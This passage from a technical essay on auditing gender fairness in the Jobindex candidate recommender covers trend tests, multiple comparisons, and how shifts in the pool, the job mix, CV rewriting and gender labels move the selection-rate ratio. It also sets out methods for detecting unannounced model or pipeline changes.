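Readers can check the published results without access to the data. With 27 months there are 351 pairs, and Var(S) is 27 × 26 × 59 / 18, or 2,301, whose square root is 48.0. For Z to pass 1.96, S must exceed 95, so tau must exceed about 0.27.

The recommender's top K had a tau of 0.32. Over 27 months, that gives an S of 111 or 113 and an uncorrected Z of 2.29 or 2.33. Kaya and Bogers report a corrected Z of 2.29, which is significant, so the Hamed-Rao correction evidently changed little or nothing. April 2023 to July 2025 is 28 months if both ends count, but the reported Z fits 27 better.

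The series may still have had serial correlation. If Kaya and Bogers applied the standard cutoff, the correction would have ignored any autocorrelation below 0.38. A true correlation of 0.3 between neighboring months, fading as before, would reduce Z to about 1.75 and raise the p-value from .022 to about .08. A correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to raise it above .05. We can't tell from the published numbers whether there was any such correlation, but we could from the monthly values.

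On jobs where recruiters skipped the slate, tau for the people they contacted was 0.20. This gives an uncorrected Z of about 1.4 (p ≈ .15), so the trend was not significant even before the correction. The reported Z of 1.08 implies that the correction raised the variance by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8. If this increase came only from autocorrelation at lag 1, that autocorrelation was between 0.40 and 0.47, and the 27 months carried about as much information as 15 or 16 independent ones.

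### A significant trend and a non-significant one may not differ

The slope was steeper for recruiters working without the recommender, at 0.0033 a month, than for the recommender, at 0.0021. Only the recruiters' trend fell short of significance, because their ratio was much noisier. The two p-values therefore do not show that the trends differed, or that the recommender became fairer while the recruiters did not.

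An auditor can compare two fairness ratios by subtracting one from the other each month and testing the differences for a trend. Movements common to both ratios, such as those caused by a shift in the candidate pool, then at least partly cancel out. The auditor would also have to correct the series of differences for serial correlation.

Kaya and Bogers do not report such a test, but we can do a rough calculation. If we read the ± figures the same way and treat the months as independent, the standard error of the slope is about 0.0008 for the recommender and 0.0021 for the recruiters. The slopes differ by 0.0012, and if the two series fluctuate independently, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0022, nearly twice the difference. These data are therefore not good evidence that one ratio rose faster than the other.

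Testing the difference between the recommender's two series could also help, since the top-K ratio rose significantly but the full-slate ratio did not. Their month-to-month changes have a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the ratios themselves, so the two series share most of their short-term noise. Taking the difference would remove that shared noise and make a slow change in the gap easier to see. A rising gap would suggest that something specific to the top of the slate was changing, possibly just the number of people recruiters contacted per job.

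### Ten series and one p-value

Kaya and Bogers tested at least ten series: three for human recruiting, two for the recommender and five for human plus AI recruiting. If ten series were independent and none had a trend, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 40%. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With ten tests, the recommender's p-value of .022 would become .22.

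That adjustment is too harsh here because the series are far from independent. The correlations among the three series for human recruiting range from 0.79 to 0.89, and the slates on checked jobs make up 63% of all slates. Ten tests on such similar data are less likely to produce a fluke than ten independent tests.

The overlap also makes the agreement between the series weaker evidence of a real rise. All ten series rose, six of them significantly, but a chance run of high months in the candidate pool could lift them all together. The six significant results are stronger evidence than one would be, but much weaker than six from independent data.

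The p-value of .022 for Kaya and Bogers' top-K series would need no adjustment for multiple tests if they had named that series in advance as the one that mattered, but they don't say they did. The p-value is modest evidence of a rise, and reading it without an adjustment would be generous. Hardison and colleagues warn against a "shotgun" approach of testing many indicators without considering the length and error structure of each. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by choosing one main series before looking at the data and treating the rest as background.

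### The number of jobs behind each ratio

The Mann-Kendall test gives every monthly ratio the same weight, so a month with 500 jobs counts as much as one with 3,000, even though the smaller month's ratio is much less certain.

The number of jobs is a better guide to the ratio's precision than the number of candidates, because candidates come in groups by job. One more vacancy for an electrician adds some 20 people to the month's total, nearly all of them men. Jobindex recruiters contacted about 50,000 candidates in an average month, counting repeats, but the ratio is less precise than it would be with 50,000 independent draws.

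Suppose women make up 70% of the top K for half the jobs and 10% for the other half, and the monthly ratio averages 0.70. Even if the pool, the model and the underlying demand for workers stayed the same, chance differences in which jobs come in would move the ratio by about 0.019 in a typical month with 2,200 jobs, and by about 0.037 with 550. These shares are invented, but the real top-K series varied by about 0.036 a month, so sampling error could easily account for a good part of that variation.

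The number of jobs may also help explain why the recruiters' series was so noisy. That series covers only the 800 or so jobs a month for which recruiters skipped the slate, while the recommender's series covers about 2,200. This difference alone should make the recruiters' ratio vary about 1.6 times as much as the recommender's. It varied about 2.4 times as much, so there must be other reasons too.

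This kind of error doesn't push a series consistently up or down, so it is more likely to hide a trend than to create one. An auditor can measure it by drawing a random sample of a month's jobs, with replacement, recalculating the ratio, and repeating this about a thousand times. The spread of the results gives a margin of error for that month. The auditor should resample whole jobs, not individual candidates, so that the people on one slate stay together. A chart showing these margins and the number of jobs each month would make it easier to judge the high ratios at the end of the recruiters' series, where two months close to parity could be the start of a trend or the result of two unusual sets of vacancies.

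## How a changing pool moves the score of a fixed model

Even a clearly significant trend does not show what caused it. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the rise at Jobindex came from a change in the makeup of the CV database "in terms of gender". An increase in women's share of the database would, on its own, have left the ratio almost unchanged. Other changes in the pool can move the ratio considerably, and so can a change in the jobs.

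### Why the share of women cancels out

In the earlier pool of 400 women and 600 men, 8.5% of the women and 11% of the men reach the slate, a ratio of 0.773. Suppose 100 men leave and 100 women join, raising women's share of the pool from 40% to 50%. The new women have the same range of CVs as the women already there, and the system still recommends everyone above the same score. It recommends 8.5% of the 500 women and 11% of the 500 men, or on average 42.5 women and 55 men. Women's share of the slate rises from 34% to 44%, but the ratio is still 0.773.

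The number of women in the pool appears twice in the calculation:

women's selection rate = (women in the pool × chance that a woman's CV scores above the cut-off) ÷ women in the pool

The factor common to every job's count of women cancels, which leaves only the chance that a woman's CV scores above the cut-off. The same happens for men. The factor still cancels when a month's jobs are combined, because it is the same for every job.

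The cancellation is not quite exact for a slate of fixed length. The slate in the example now has 97.5 people, so the cut-off has to drop slightly to fill all 100 places. If scores follow a normal distribution, this raises the ratio from 0.773 to 0.774.

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) calls a change in group shares "demographic shift". It lists this separately from changes in people's characteristics and in how many people merit a positive decision, and notes that most real shifts combine several kinds. An auditor who finds more women in the pool should therefore check for the other changes too.

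Kaya and Bogers's explanation would work well for women's share of the slate, which is a different score from the ratio. For the ratio to change, the women or men in the database in 2025 must have differed from those in 2023 in some way other than their number.

### The mix of occupations within each group

The candidates in a later pool may do different work from those in an earlier one. Suppose a pool has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, all in either office work or the trades. The system selects 4% of women and 5% of men in office work, and 6% of women and 10% of men in the trades. These rates never change. The men stay evenly split between the two fields, but the number of women in office work falls from 800 to 600.

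| | Women selected in office work | Women selected in the trades | Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 32 of 800 | 12 of 200 | 4.4% | 7.5% | 0.587 |
| Later | 24 of 600 | 24 of 400 | 4.8% | 7.5% | 0.640 |

Within each field, women's and men's chances of selection have not changed, so the ratio is still 0.8 in office work and 0.6 in the trades. The overall ratio rises because more women are now in the field where the system selects more people. Women make up half the pool the whole time, so monthly counts of women and men would not show this shift.

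(The later row has 123 people selected in total, against 119 at first. If there are only 119 places, the cut-off must rise slightly. As long as this lowers all four rates in the same proportion, the ratio stays at 0.640.)

The ratio also changes when men move. If 100 men leave the trades for office work and no women move, men's rate falls from 7.5% to 7% and the ratio rises from 0.587 to 0.629.

When part of a group moves from one field to another, the group's overall rate changes by the share that moves times the difference between the group's rates in the two fields. Here, 20% of the women move to a field where women's rate is 2 percentage points higher, so their overall rate rises by 0.4 points.

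The overall ratio is 0.587 at first, lower than the ratio in either field, because most women are in the field where selection is rarer for everyone. So it isn't an average of the two fields' ratios.

The increase in this example, 0.053, is about as large as the rise in the Jobindex top K. But it required a fifth of the women to change field, which seems a lot for 27 months. Jobindex has 87 job categories, and if selection rates differ more between some of them than between the two invented fields, a smaller shift would produce the same increase. Kaya and Bogers found average ratios in the most gender-skewed categories ranging from 0.37 in telecommunications and data communication to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. But those ratios describe the people recruiters contacted, and a calculation like the one above needs the model's selection rates in each category.

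### The mix of jobs

How many people the system selects from a field also depends on how many jobs come in, so a change in demand can move the ratio even if the pool stays the same.

Suppose the pool is the original one, with 800 women in office work and 200 in the trades, but Jobindex gets 10% more office jobs and 10% fewer jobs in the trades, and selection rates change in proportion. Women's rates become 4.4% in office work and 5.4% in the trades, and men's become 5.5% and 9%. The system then selects 46 women and 72.5 men, for a ratio of 0.634. This change in vacancies raises the ratio almost as much as moving a fifth of the women did.

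A larger shift, with 50% more office jobs and 50% fewer jobs in the trades, would give 54 women and 62.5 men. The ratio would be 0.864, higher than the ratio in either field alone.

These rates are invented, but they suggest that a change in the mix of jobs could explain the Jobindex rise at least as plausibly as a change in the mix of people. Jobindex could check the mix of jobs fairly easily, because its copywriters assign every job posting to one or more of the 87 categories when it arrives. The categories for CVs are less certain, since they come from an automatic classifier.

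The score depends on the mix of jobs in the data, which may differ from the mix employers are advertising. Kaya and Bogers assign each job to the month in which a recruiter completed it, so a backlog of construction jobs can affect the score months after the postings arrive. They also left out jobs that involved more than one recruiter, about one in nine of the original 66,654. If such jobs are more common in some fields, a change in how recruiters share work would change the mix in the data even if demand stayed steady.

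### Competition for a fixed number of places

The cut-off for a slate of 100 is the score of the 100th-ranked candidate, so it rises when more people compete. If the two groups' scores have different distributions, a higher cut-off can change the ratio even if both groups grow at the same pace.

Suppose half the pool are women, and women's and men's scores for a job are normally distributed with the same spread, but women's mean is 0.2 standard deviations lower.

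| Candidates | Cut-off, in standard deviations above men's mean | Women on the slate | Men on the slate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 41 | 59 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 1.55 | 40 | 60 | 0.66 |

Doubling the pool lowers the ratio by 0.04, although the gap between the groups' average scores stays the same. A small difference in averages affects the ratio more when the cutoff is high. If the two groups' scores form overlapping bell curves, almost as many women as men score above a cutoff near the middle, but as the cutoff rises, the number of women above it falls proportionally faster than the number of men.

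The direction depends on the shape of the curves. If women's scores were also more spread out than men's, a high enough cut-off would favor women.

At Jobindex, women on average do better near the top of the slate than on the slate as a whole. The simple curves in the table would produce the opposite pattern, which suggests that the Jobindex curves have a different shape. A growing pool might therefore have raised the ratio there.

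The database grew by about an eighth between Kaya and Bogers's two papers. If the new CVs resembled the old ones, the top 100 people from the larger database would be similar to the top 89 from the smaller one. The ratio rises by 0.057 as the list shortens from 100 people to about 23, so shortening it to 89 should add roughly 0.005 (interpolating on a logarithmic scale). That is less than a tenth of the rise in the top-K series, and the database would have had to roughly quadruple to produce the whole rise. The comparison is imperfect because K differs between jobs and the top-K figure gives more weight to jobs with many contacted candidates, but growth alone still looks far too small to explain the rise.

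### Who is online

Kaya and Bogers count only the CVs that were online in a given month. This is sensible, but it makes the ratio depend on who was looking for work that month.

The effect of a candidate's departure on the score depends on whether that candidate was being recommended. In the first section's example, the ratio rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when 50 women who were not on the slate went offline. Suppose instead that 20 of the 34 women on the slate find jobs and take their CVs down. The next 20 candidates in line, 7 women and 13 men, replace them, in about the same mix as the original slate. The slate now includes 21 of the 380 women in the pool and 79 of the 600 men, so the ratio drops to 0.42. A manager who saw only the score would think that something had gone badly wrong, although the pool lost its most sought-after women because they found work.

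Such swings mostly average out over hundreds of jobs a month, but a lasting difference in who leaves the pool does not. If employers began hiring women more quickly than men, the women still online at any time would increasingly be the ones the system ranks lower.

The score also depends on how long each group stays online. If a monthly pool includes everybody who was online at any point, someone who was there for one week counts as much as someone who was there for four, even though the system could recommend the first person for only a quarter of the jobs. Suppose women and men have the same chance of a recommendation each day, but women stay online for an average of 20 days of the month and men for 24. The ratio of women's recommendation rate to men's would be 20/24, or 0.83, instead of 1. An auditor can avoid this by dividing each group's recommendations by the total number of days its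 members spent online.

### Rewritten CVs

The pool also changes when the same people rewrite their CVs. The model hasn't changed, because it would still give the old text the old score. If everyone's score goes up by the same amount, the ranking and the ratio stay the same. The ratio changes if one group gains more than the other, whether through new qualifications or only through better wording.

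Chatbots have made better wording much easier to get. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, five months before the Jobindex series begins, so job seekers were taking up such tools throughout the series. They can do so quickly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that after one job platform added an AI writing tool, 64.6% of users with access tried it and 16.8% of all cover letters came from it.

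There is good evidence that some automatic screeners favour AI-written text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common. When the same models screened the CVs, most favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after controls for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates whose CVs came from the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smaller in agriculture and automotive work. Since men and women tend to work in different fields, this variation could move the ratio even if both used AI writing tools equally often.

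The effect may be smaller when a screener has more information about the candidate. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates and nine models score them from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, the writing model with the highest-scoring letters raised its users' scores by 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, which was the same whichever model wrote the letter, the largest gain was 0.12 points. From the CV alone, well-suited candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately suited ones, so the choice of tool mattered little by comparison, though it still affected close calls. In the worst pairing of tools, about 2 of 25 well-suited candidates lost out to weaker ones.

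Both experiments used general-purpose chatbots as screeners, whereas the Jobindex model is a specialized ranker. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 search models, which are closer to the Jobindex model than chatbots are. They used 14 collections of ordinary passages and AI-written versions with the same meaning. The five models already trained on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages ranked the AI versions higher in almost every collection. The other eight showed no consistent preference, but when Huang and colleagues trained three of them on such examples, all three shifted toward AI text. Their explanation is that passages labeled relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest, so a model can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance, and AI text is fluent.

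This may not carry over to Jobindex, because Huang and colleagues did not test cross-encoders or CVs. The Jobindex model also learned from the replies of people whom recruiters had already chosen to contact. If recruiters favor well-written CVs, both the interested and the uninterested people in the training data had them, so the model is less likely to have learned to treat good writing as a sign of a match.

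The other unknown is whether Danish men and women use AI differently when they write CVs. The available surveys ask about work, where men have been ahead:

- *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and found women 16 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work.
- In Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026), a survey of 1,000 working Danes, 18% of women and 26% of men used AI at work every day. Among workers aged 18 to 30, 46% of women and 63% of men had obtained their own access to AI tools, which may be a better guide to what people do with their own CVs.
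- *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found a gap of only 4.1 points in use at work across 35 European countries, and cites later research that found much smaller differences by late 2025.

In the 2,000-candidate example, suppose an AI rewrite raises a CV's score by 0.2 standard deviations, and that 40% of men and 30% of women use one. The ratio falls from 0.66 to 0.63, then returns to 0.66 if everyone eventually uses a rewrite. AI rewrites would therefore tend to lower women's ratio while a larger share of men used them, and raise it as women caught up. For the ratio to rise steadily from April 2023, women would have had to start catching up very early or gain more from each rewrite. Either is possible, but nothing in these surveys suggests it.

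### Changes in how many people qualify

Occupation and CV wording matter partly because they affect who looks qualified for a job. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens to different fairness scores when only the qualified share of each group changes. They write about classifiers in general, with diseases and loans among their examples, so the result applies to candidates too.

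Demographic parity is the standard behind the selection-rate ratio. Equalized odds is a different standard, which requires women and men to have the same true positive rate (TPR), the chance that a qualified candidate is selected, and the same false positive rate (FPR), the chance that an unqualified candidate is selected.

The theorem allows the share of qualified women to change between two periods, but assumes that the content of their CVs has the same distribution in both. It makes the same assumption about unqualified women and about qualified and unqualified men. A frozen model then gives qualified women the same distribution of scores in both periods. With a fixed threshold, the same proportion of them passes, so their TPR is unchanged. The same reasoning applies to men's TPR and to the FPR of both women and men. Equalized odds depends only on these rates, so a system that meets it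 in the first period still meets it in the second.

A group's overall selection rate, which Asiaee and Aryan call its acceptance rate (AR), does change:

AR = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Here π is the share of the group that is qualified. When π rises by one percentage point, the selection rate rises by TPR − FPR percentage points. For example, a system might select 50% of qualified people (the TPR) and 5% of unqualified people (the FPR), regardless of gender. If 20% of men are qualified, men's selection rate is 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 5%, or 14%. The table shows the results for different shares of qualified women.

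| Qualified women | Women's selection rate | Selection-rate ratio | Women's TPR ÷ men's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.25% | 0.52 | 1 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.68 | 1 |
| 15% | 11.75% | 0.84 | 1 |
| 20% | 14% | 1 | 1 |

An increase from 10% to 15% moves the ratio across the four-fifths threshold, even though the model is unchanged and treats each kind of candidate as it did before.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only if the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. In the example, both groups' qualified shares would have to change by the same number of percentage points.

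If the ratio of women's to men's selection rates isn't 1 to begin with, it changes even when the qualified share of both groups rises by the same number of points. If qualified women go from 10% to 15% and qualified men from 20% to 25%, the selection rates rise to 11.75% and 16.25%. The difference stays at 4.5 points, but the ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.72. At Jobindex, where the ratio has been well below 1 throughout, it could rise because the database matches the jobs better overall, without any change specific to women.

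In simulations, the gap in equalized odds stayed at about 0.03 at every size of shift, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost zero to over 0.2. Asiaee and Aryan built the simulated data to satisfy their assumption, so the results confirm the algebra but can't show how often real populations change in this way. The assumption would fail if candidates rewrote their CVs, because qualified people's CVs would no longer look the same as before.

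Assuming a fixed threshold is a bigger problem for a candidate recommender, because the cut-off depends on the pool. On a slate of 100, an increase in qualified women raises the cut-off, which lowers everyone's TPR and FPR. Equalized odds still holds if qualified women and qualified men have the same distribution of scores, and unqualified women and men do too, because any cut-off then passes the same share of women and men in each group. Otherwise, the gap between women and men can change. Suppose scores are normally distributed among qualified women and qualified men, with the same spread but a mean 0.2 standard deviations lower for women. A cut-off that half of the qualified men pass lets through 42% of the qualified women, so the TPR ratio is 0.84. If competition raises the cut-off until only a quarter of the qualified men pass, 19% of the qualified women do, and the ratio falls to 0.76.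 So even a fairness score calculated only from qualified people can change because the pool grew.

### Would a score that ignores the pool be better?

A company that wants to know whether its model treats qualified women and men alike might prefer to monitor the TPR ratio, usually called equal opportunity. It is less sensitive than the selection-rate ratio to changes in who is in the pool, so an unexplained change in it would be a stronger reason to examine the model.

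But tracking only equal opportunity would miss changes the company should know about. If the share of qualified women fell from 15% to 5%, the selection-rate ratio in the table would fall from 0.84 to 0.52, while equal opportunity would stay at 1. Perhaps qualified women left the site because recruiters seldom contacted them, or because the jobs on offer suited them less. Asiaee and Aryan warn practitioners not to use population shifts to dismiss legitimate fairness concerns.

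Equal opportunity also requires knowing who is qualified, including among people nobody selected. Jobindex does not learn who gets hired. Of the people recruiters contacted, 14.9% replied positively, 13.7% replied negatively and 71.5% did not reply, and a positive reply shows interest more than ability. Jobindex has no replies from anyone else in the database. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that equal opportunity assumes the labels are free of bias. If Jobindex used recruiters' past choices as the labels, any bias in those choices would affect who counts as qualified.

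A group's TPR also moves in large steps when few of its members are qualified. If two of the nine people suited to a specialist job are women, women's TPR for that job can only be 0, 50% or 100%. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) examined six fairness measures across every possible outcome for a group of 56 people. With few qualified people, equal opportunity could take only a few values and often could not be calculated. It was also unstable when they trained classifiers on US income data, while the difference in selection rates stayed fairly steady.

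That steadiness is consistent with Asiaee and Aryan. Demographic parity drifts mainly when the share of high earners changes differently for women and men, and Brzezinski and colleagues did not test that case. They kept the proportion of women the same among high and low earners, so the share of high earners always changed equally for women and men.

For Jobindex, the ratio within each job category is a practical compromise. It doesn't require an auditor to decide who is qualified. If the auditor keeps the categories separate, it also removes most of the effect of people moving between occupations and of changes in the mix of jobs. Calculating these ratios for each month's slates would show whether the recommender's ratio rose within occupations or only in the total. Competition for places and rewritten CVs would still affect the ratios within categories.

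## Checking that the model and the measurement have stayed the same

The previous section's calculations assume that the system gives the same CV the same score throughout. For Jobindex, the evidence is Kaya and Bogers' statement that nobody retrained the model during the 27 months. They are in a good position to know, but scores can change without retraining, and they do not report testing whether this happened.

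### What can change around frozen weights

The trained model is only one of the programs that turn a CV database into a slate, and engineers can update the others at any time. The table lists typical changes and whether rescoring a stored set of CVs would reveal them.

| Change | Effect | Visible in stored CVs' scores? |
|---|---|---|
| New software for extracting text from CVs | The model reads different text | Yes, if the set includes the original files |
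| New limit on text length | Long CVs lose their last pages | Yes, if the set includes long CVs |
| New software version, hardware or numerical precision | Many scores shift slightly | Yes |
| Vendor replaces the model | Scores and ranks shift, perhaps a lot | Yes |
| New search filter or category classifier before scoring | Different CVs reach the model | No |
| New slate length | The cut-off moves | No |
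| New business rule, such as hiding people contacted last week | Some top candidates disappear | No |

It is easy to overlook filters that decide which CVs the model scores. A cross-encoder is slow, and scoring 180,000 CVs against each of 2,200 jobs would take nearly 400 million calculations a month. Many companies with such a model therefore run a quick search first and score only the CVs it returns. Kaya and Bogers don't say whether Jobindex does this. If it does, and the search relies on the automatic classifier that assigns CVs to job categories, an update to the classifier could keep some women's CVs from reaching the model.

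At Jobindex, women do better near the top of the slate, so slate length affects the full-slate ratio. Halving the slate to 50 would raise that ratio by roughly 0.03, by the same interpolation as before, even if every score stayed the same.

### Scoring the same CVs every month

A company can check for model change directly:

1. Choose a fixed set of job-CV pairs, for example 200 past jobs with 50 CVs each. Cover all job categories, both genders, long and short CVs, and every file format.
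2. Store the postings and CVs exactly as they arrived. A set of already extracted text would bypass the extraction software.
3. Score the set several times on the first day. The differences between these runs are numerical noise.
4. Score the set again every month, through the same software that handles real jobs.
5. Compare each score with its original value, and compare the order of the CVs for each job.
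6. Treat any difference beyond the noise as a model change, and look up what engineers altered that month.

The date of a test can affect how the software reads a stored CV. If the software calculates experience from "2021 to present", the candidate appears to gain a month of experience every month, so the test should run with the original date.

Noise can be surprisingly large. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, and the probabilities it assigned to possible next words fluctuated around their averages throughout. Such fluctuations arise partly because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different machines. Fairness software can also add randomness. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, got different results from identical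 runs of a tool that adjusts decisions to make them fairer, until he fixed the tool's random seed.

Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test to tell changes from noise. It compares the difference between two periods' average outputs with the differences that arise when outputs are shuffled between the periods. In trials on small open models, the test could detect a single step of further training. It would also work for matching scores.

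One short prompt was enough in those trials because further training affects nearly all of a model's outputs. But a software fault may affect very few. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. At the initial rate, a test of 20 requests would have had an 85% chance of missing it.

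A model change may leave the rankings, and therefore fairness, unchanged. An auditor can measure the effect by recommending the top 5 of the 50 CVs for each stored job, once with the old scores and once with the new. If the ratio goes from 0.70 to 0.73, the update probably accounts for about 0.03 of any rise in the live series, provided the set resembles the live pool.

### What the stored scores leave out

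To cover filters, slate length and business rules, the company can also keep a small fixed database of a few thousand CVs and let the whole system produce slates from it. (Replay, which the next section covers, does this with snapshots of the entire pool.)

Tests that query the model directly can also miss changes elsewhere in the product. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a caching bug and an instruction to keep answers short. The API, which other companies use to access the models directly, was unaffected, so a test run through it would have missed these problems. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop in performance.

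A test on the first of each month would have missed one of the 2025 bugs, which affected two Claude models only from August 25 to 28. Scoring 10,000 pairs takes much less compute than a month of normal operation, so a company could easily run the test every week.

The set also becomes outdated. Chatbots wrote few of the CVs from early 2023, so a set built from those CVs can't show how a software update affects chatbot-written ones. The company can add new pairs every year while keeping the old ones.

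### When another company runs the model

Many employers rent a recommender or build one on a language model that another company hosts. They can compare inputs with outputs, but they can't inspect the weights or the record of updates. Barcelona's public employment agency, for example, had no access to its vendor's matching logic.

Hosted models sometimes change while their names stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a model would change about twice in 27 months. The number of suspected changes varied widely by host, from none on 19 OpenAI endpoints to nine on 14 Fireworks endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. The researchers describe responses from four hosts,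 none of which confirmed a change.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. One change matched an entry in the public log of the host, Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Under its *Deprecations* policy, the company does this after three days' notice if it considers the new model an upgrade. A customer who misses the notice can keep using the old name without knowing that their requests go to a different model.

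Replacing the language model behind a hiring tool could reverse its gender gap. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 language models to screen the same pairs of candidates, identical except for gender and name, for about 6,000 real US job postings. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models favored women, by up to 5.80 points, and the other two, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, showed no significant gap. Because every model screened the same candidates for the same jobs, the differences must come from the models.

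An outsider who sees slates but not scores needs test cases whose results change when the model changes slightly. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues used prompts for which a model's most likely first words were almost tied. Even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, so one of the words stops appearing. The equivalent for a recommender is a CV ranked near 100th on a slate of 100. But the outsider would have to supply the entire test pool, since new competitors in a live database could push the CV off the slate even if the model hadn't changed.

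*You've Changed* (2025) detects a change in a language model by comparing the distributions of features such as word count in its answers. An employer who applied this method to a recommender's live scores could mistake a change in the candidate pool for a change in the model. Scoring the same fixed set of test cases each time avoids this problem, though a vendor could in principle recognize the test cases and score only those consistently.

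### What an auditor can prove about future updates

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) works out how much data an outside auditor needs if the owner may replace the model. It measures fairness by statistical parity, defined as the difference between two groups' selection rates, not their ratio. The auditor gets a random sample of people with the current model's decisions, and the owner discloses the class of models it might switch to. In weak auditing, the auditor must estimate the current gap and find one model in that class whose gap is as close to it as possible. In strong auditing, the auditor must find all the models that preserve the gap.

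The difficulty of auditing depends on how many different ways the models in the class can treat the two groups. Suppose a sample contains two men and one woman. The eight possible selections produce only five different gaps in selection rate, because it doesn't matter which man the model picks, and selecting everyone gives the same gap as selecting nobody. Ajarra and Basu turn this kind of count into a measure called the SP dimension. They prove that weak auditing is possible if and only if the SP dimension is finite, and that the sample must grow at least in proportion to it. Halving the tolerated error requires at least four times as many people.

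For a finite class, their upper bound on the sample size is of the order of:

(18/ε²) × ln(8 × number of models / δ)

Here ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 possible models, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a δ of 5%, this gives a sample of about 86,000 people. Smaller samples may be enough in practice. In experiments, 1,000 people were sufficient to estimate the gap to within 2.3 percentage points on criminal justice data and 0.8 percentage points on school data.

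These guarantees are of limited help with unannounced updates, because they require the owner to disclose the possible replacements. They also assume that people come from one fixed population, which is not true when the candidate pool changes. An update that preserves the gap may still recommend entirely different women, which the fixed-set check would reveal but the ratio would not. An employer can ask for a contract that requires notice of every update, and rerun the fixed set each time.

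### When the gender labels change

A ratio can also drift because the auditor's information about gender changes. In September 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender, so that recruiters could not take it into account. Where gender is missing, Kaya and Bogers infer it from the person's first name, using the more common gender for that name among about 600,000 people who had stated theirs.

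In a test on people with a stated gender, the method labeled 94.5% of them, with an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 99.25 out of 100. In the CV dataset, however, 41.1% of CVs have a stated gender, 36.2% have an inferred one, and nearly 23% have neither. The method therefore failed for about 38% of the CVs without a stated gender, compared with 5.5% of the people in the test. It fails when the name is blank or not in the table, and both may be more common among newer users.

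The share of users with a stated gender has almost certainly fallen over the 27 months, since no new user has one and earlier users gradually leave. This steady shift could produce a false trend in two ways.

First, wrong gender labels make the two groups look more alike. In the earlier pool of 400 women and 600 men, 34 women and 66 men were on the slate, so the true ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.773. The table shows the measured ratio when women and men are equally likely to be mislabeled, whether or not they are on the slate.

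| Wrong labels | Measured ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.773 |
| 0.75% | 0.776 |
| 5% | 0.795 |
| 10% | 0.818 |

Wrong labels have a negligible effect at about the error rate in the Jobindex test, 0.75%. They could explain a rise of 0.055 only if the labelling method had become far less accurate for newer users.

Missing labels could move the measured ratio further, because it leaves out anyone whose gender is unknown. Suppose 40 of the women and 60 of the men lose their labels, including 1 woman and 6 men on the slate. The measured ratio becomes (33/360) ÷ (60/540), or 0.825. It has risen by 0.05 and crossed the four-fifths line, although the pool and the slate haven't changed. This requires the unlabeled women to be selected at a much lower rate than other women, while the unlabeled men are selected at about the same rate as other men. If labels go missing independently of selection, the ratio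 stays the same on average.

The Jobindex trends held for CVs with a stated gender, which is good evidence against both explanations. But these users all registered before September 2021 and may differ from newer ones.

An auditor can check the measurement every month by:

- reporting the shares of stated, inferred and unknown gender, both in the pool and on the slates;
- testing the name table on recent users who volunteer their gender;
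- recalculating the whole series whenever the table or the job category classifier changes, so that every month uses the same version.

Assuming the worst about unknown genders is less useful because the range of possible results is wide. In the example with 100 missing labels, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.15, depending on the genders of the unlabeled people. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) discusses methods that correct a disparity estimate for inference errors, but to use them an auditor needs to know how often those errors occur.

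### Combining the two checks

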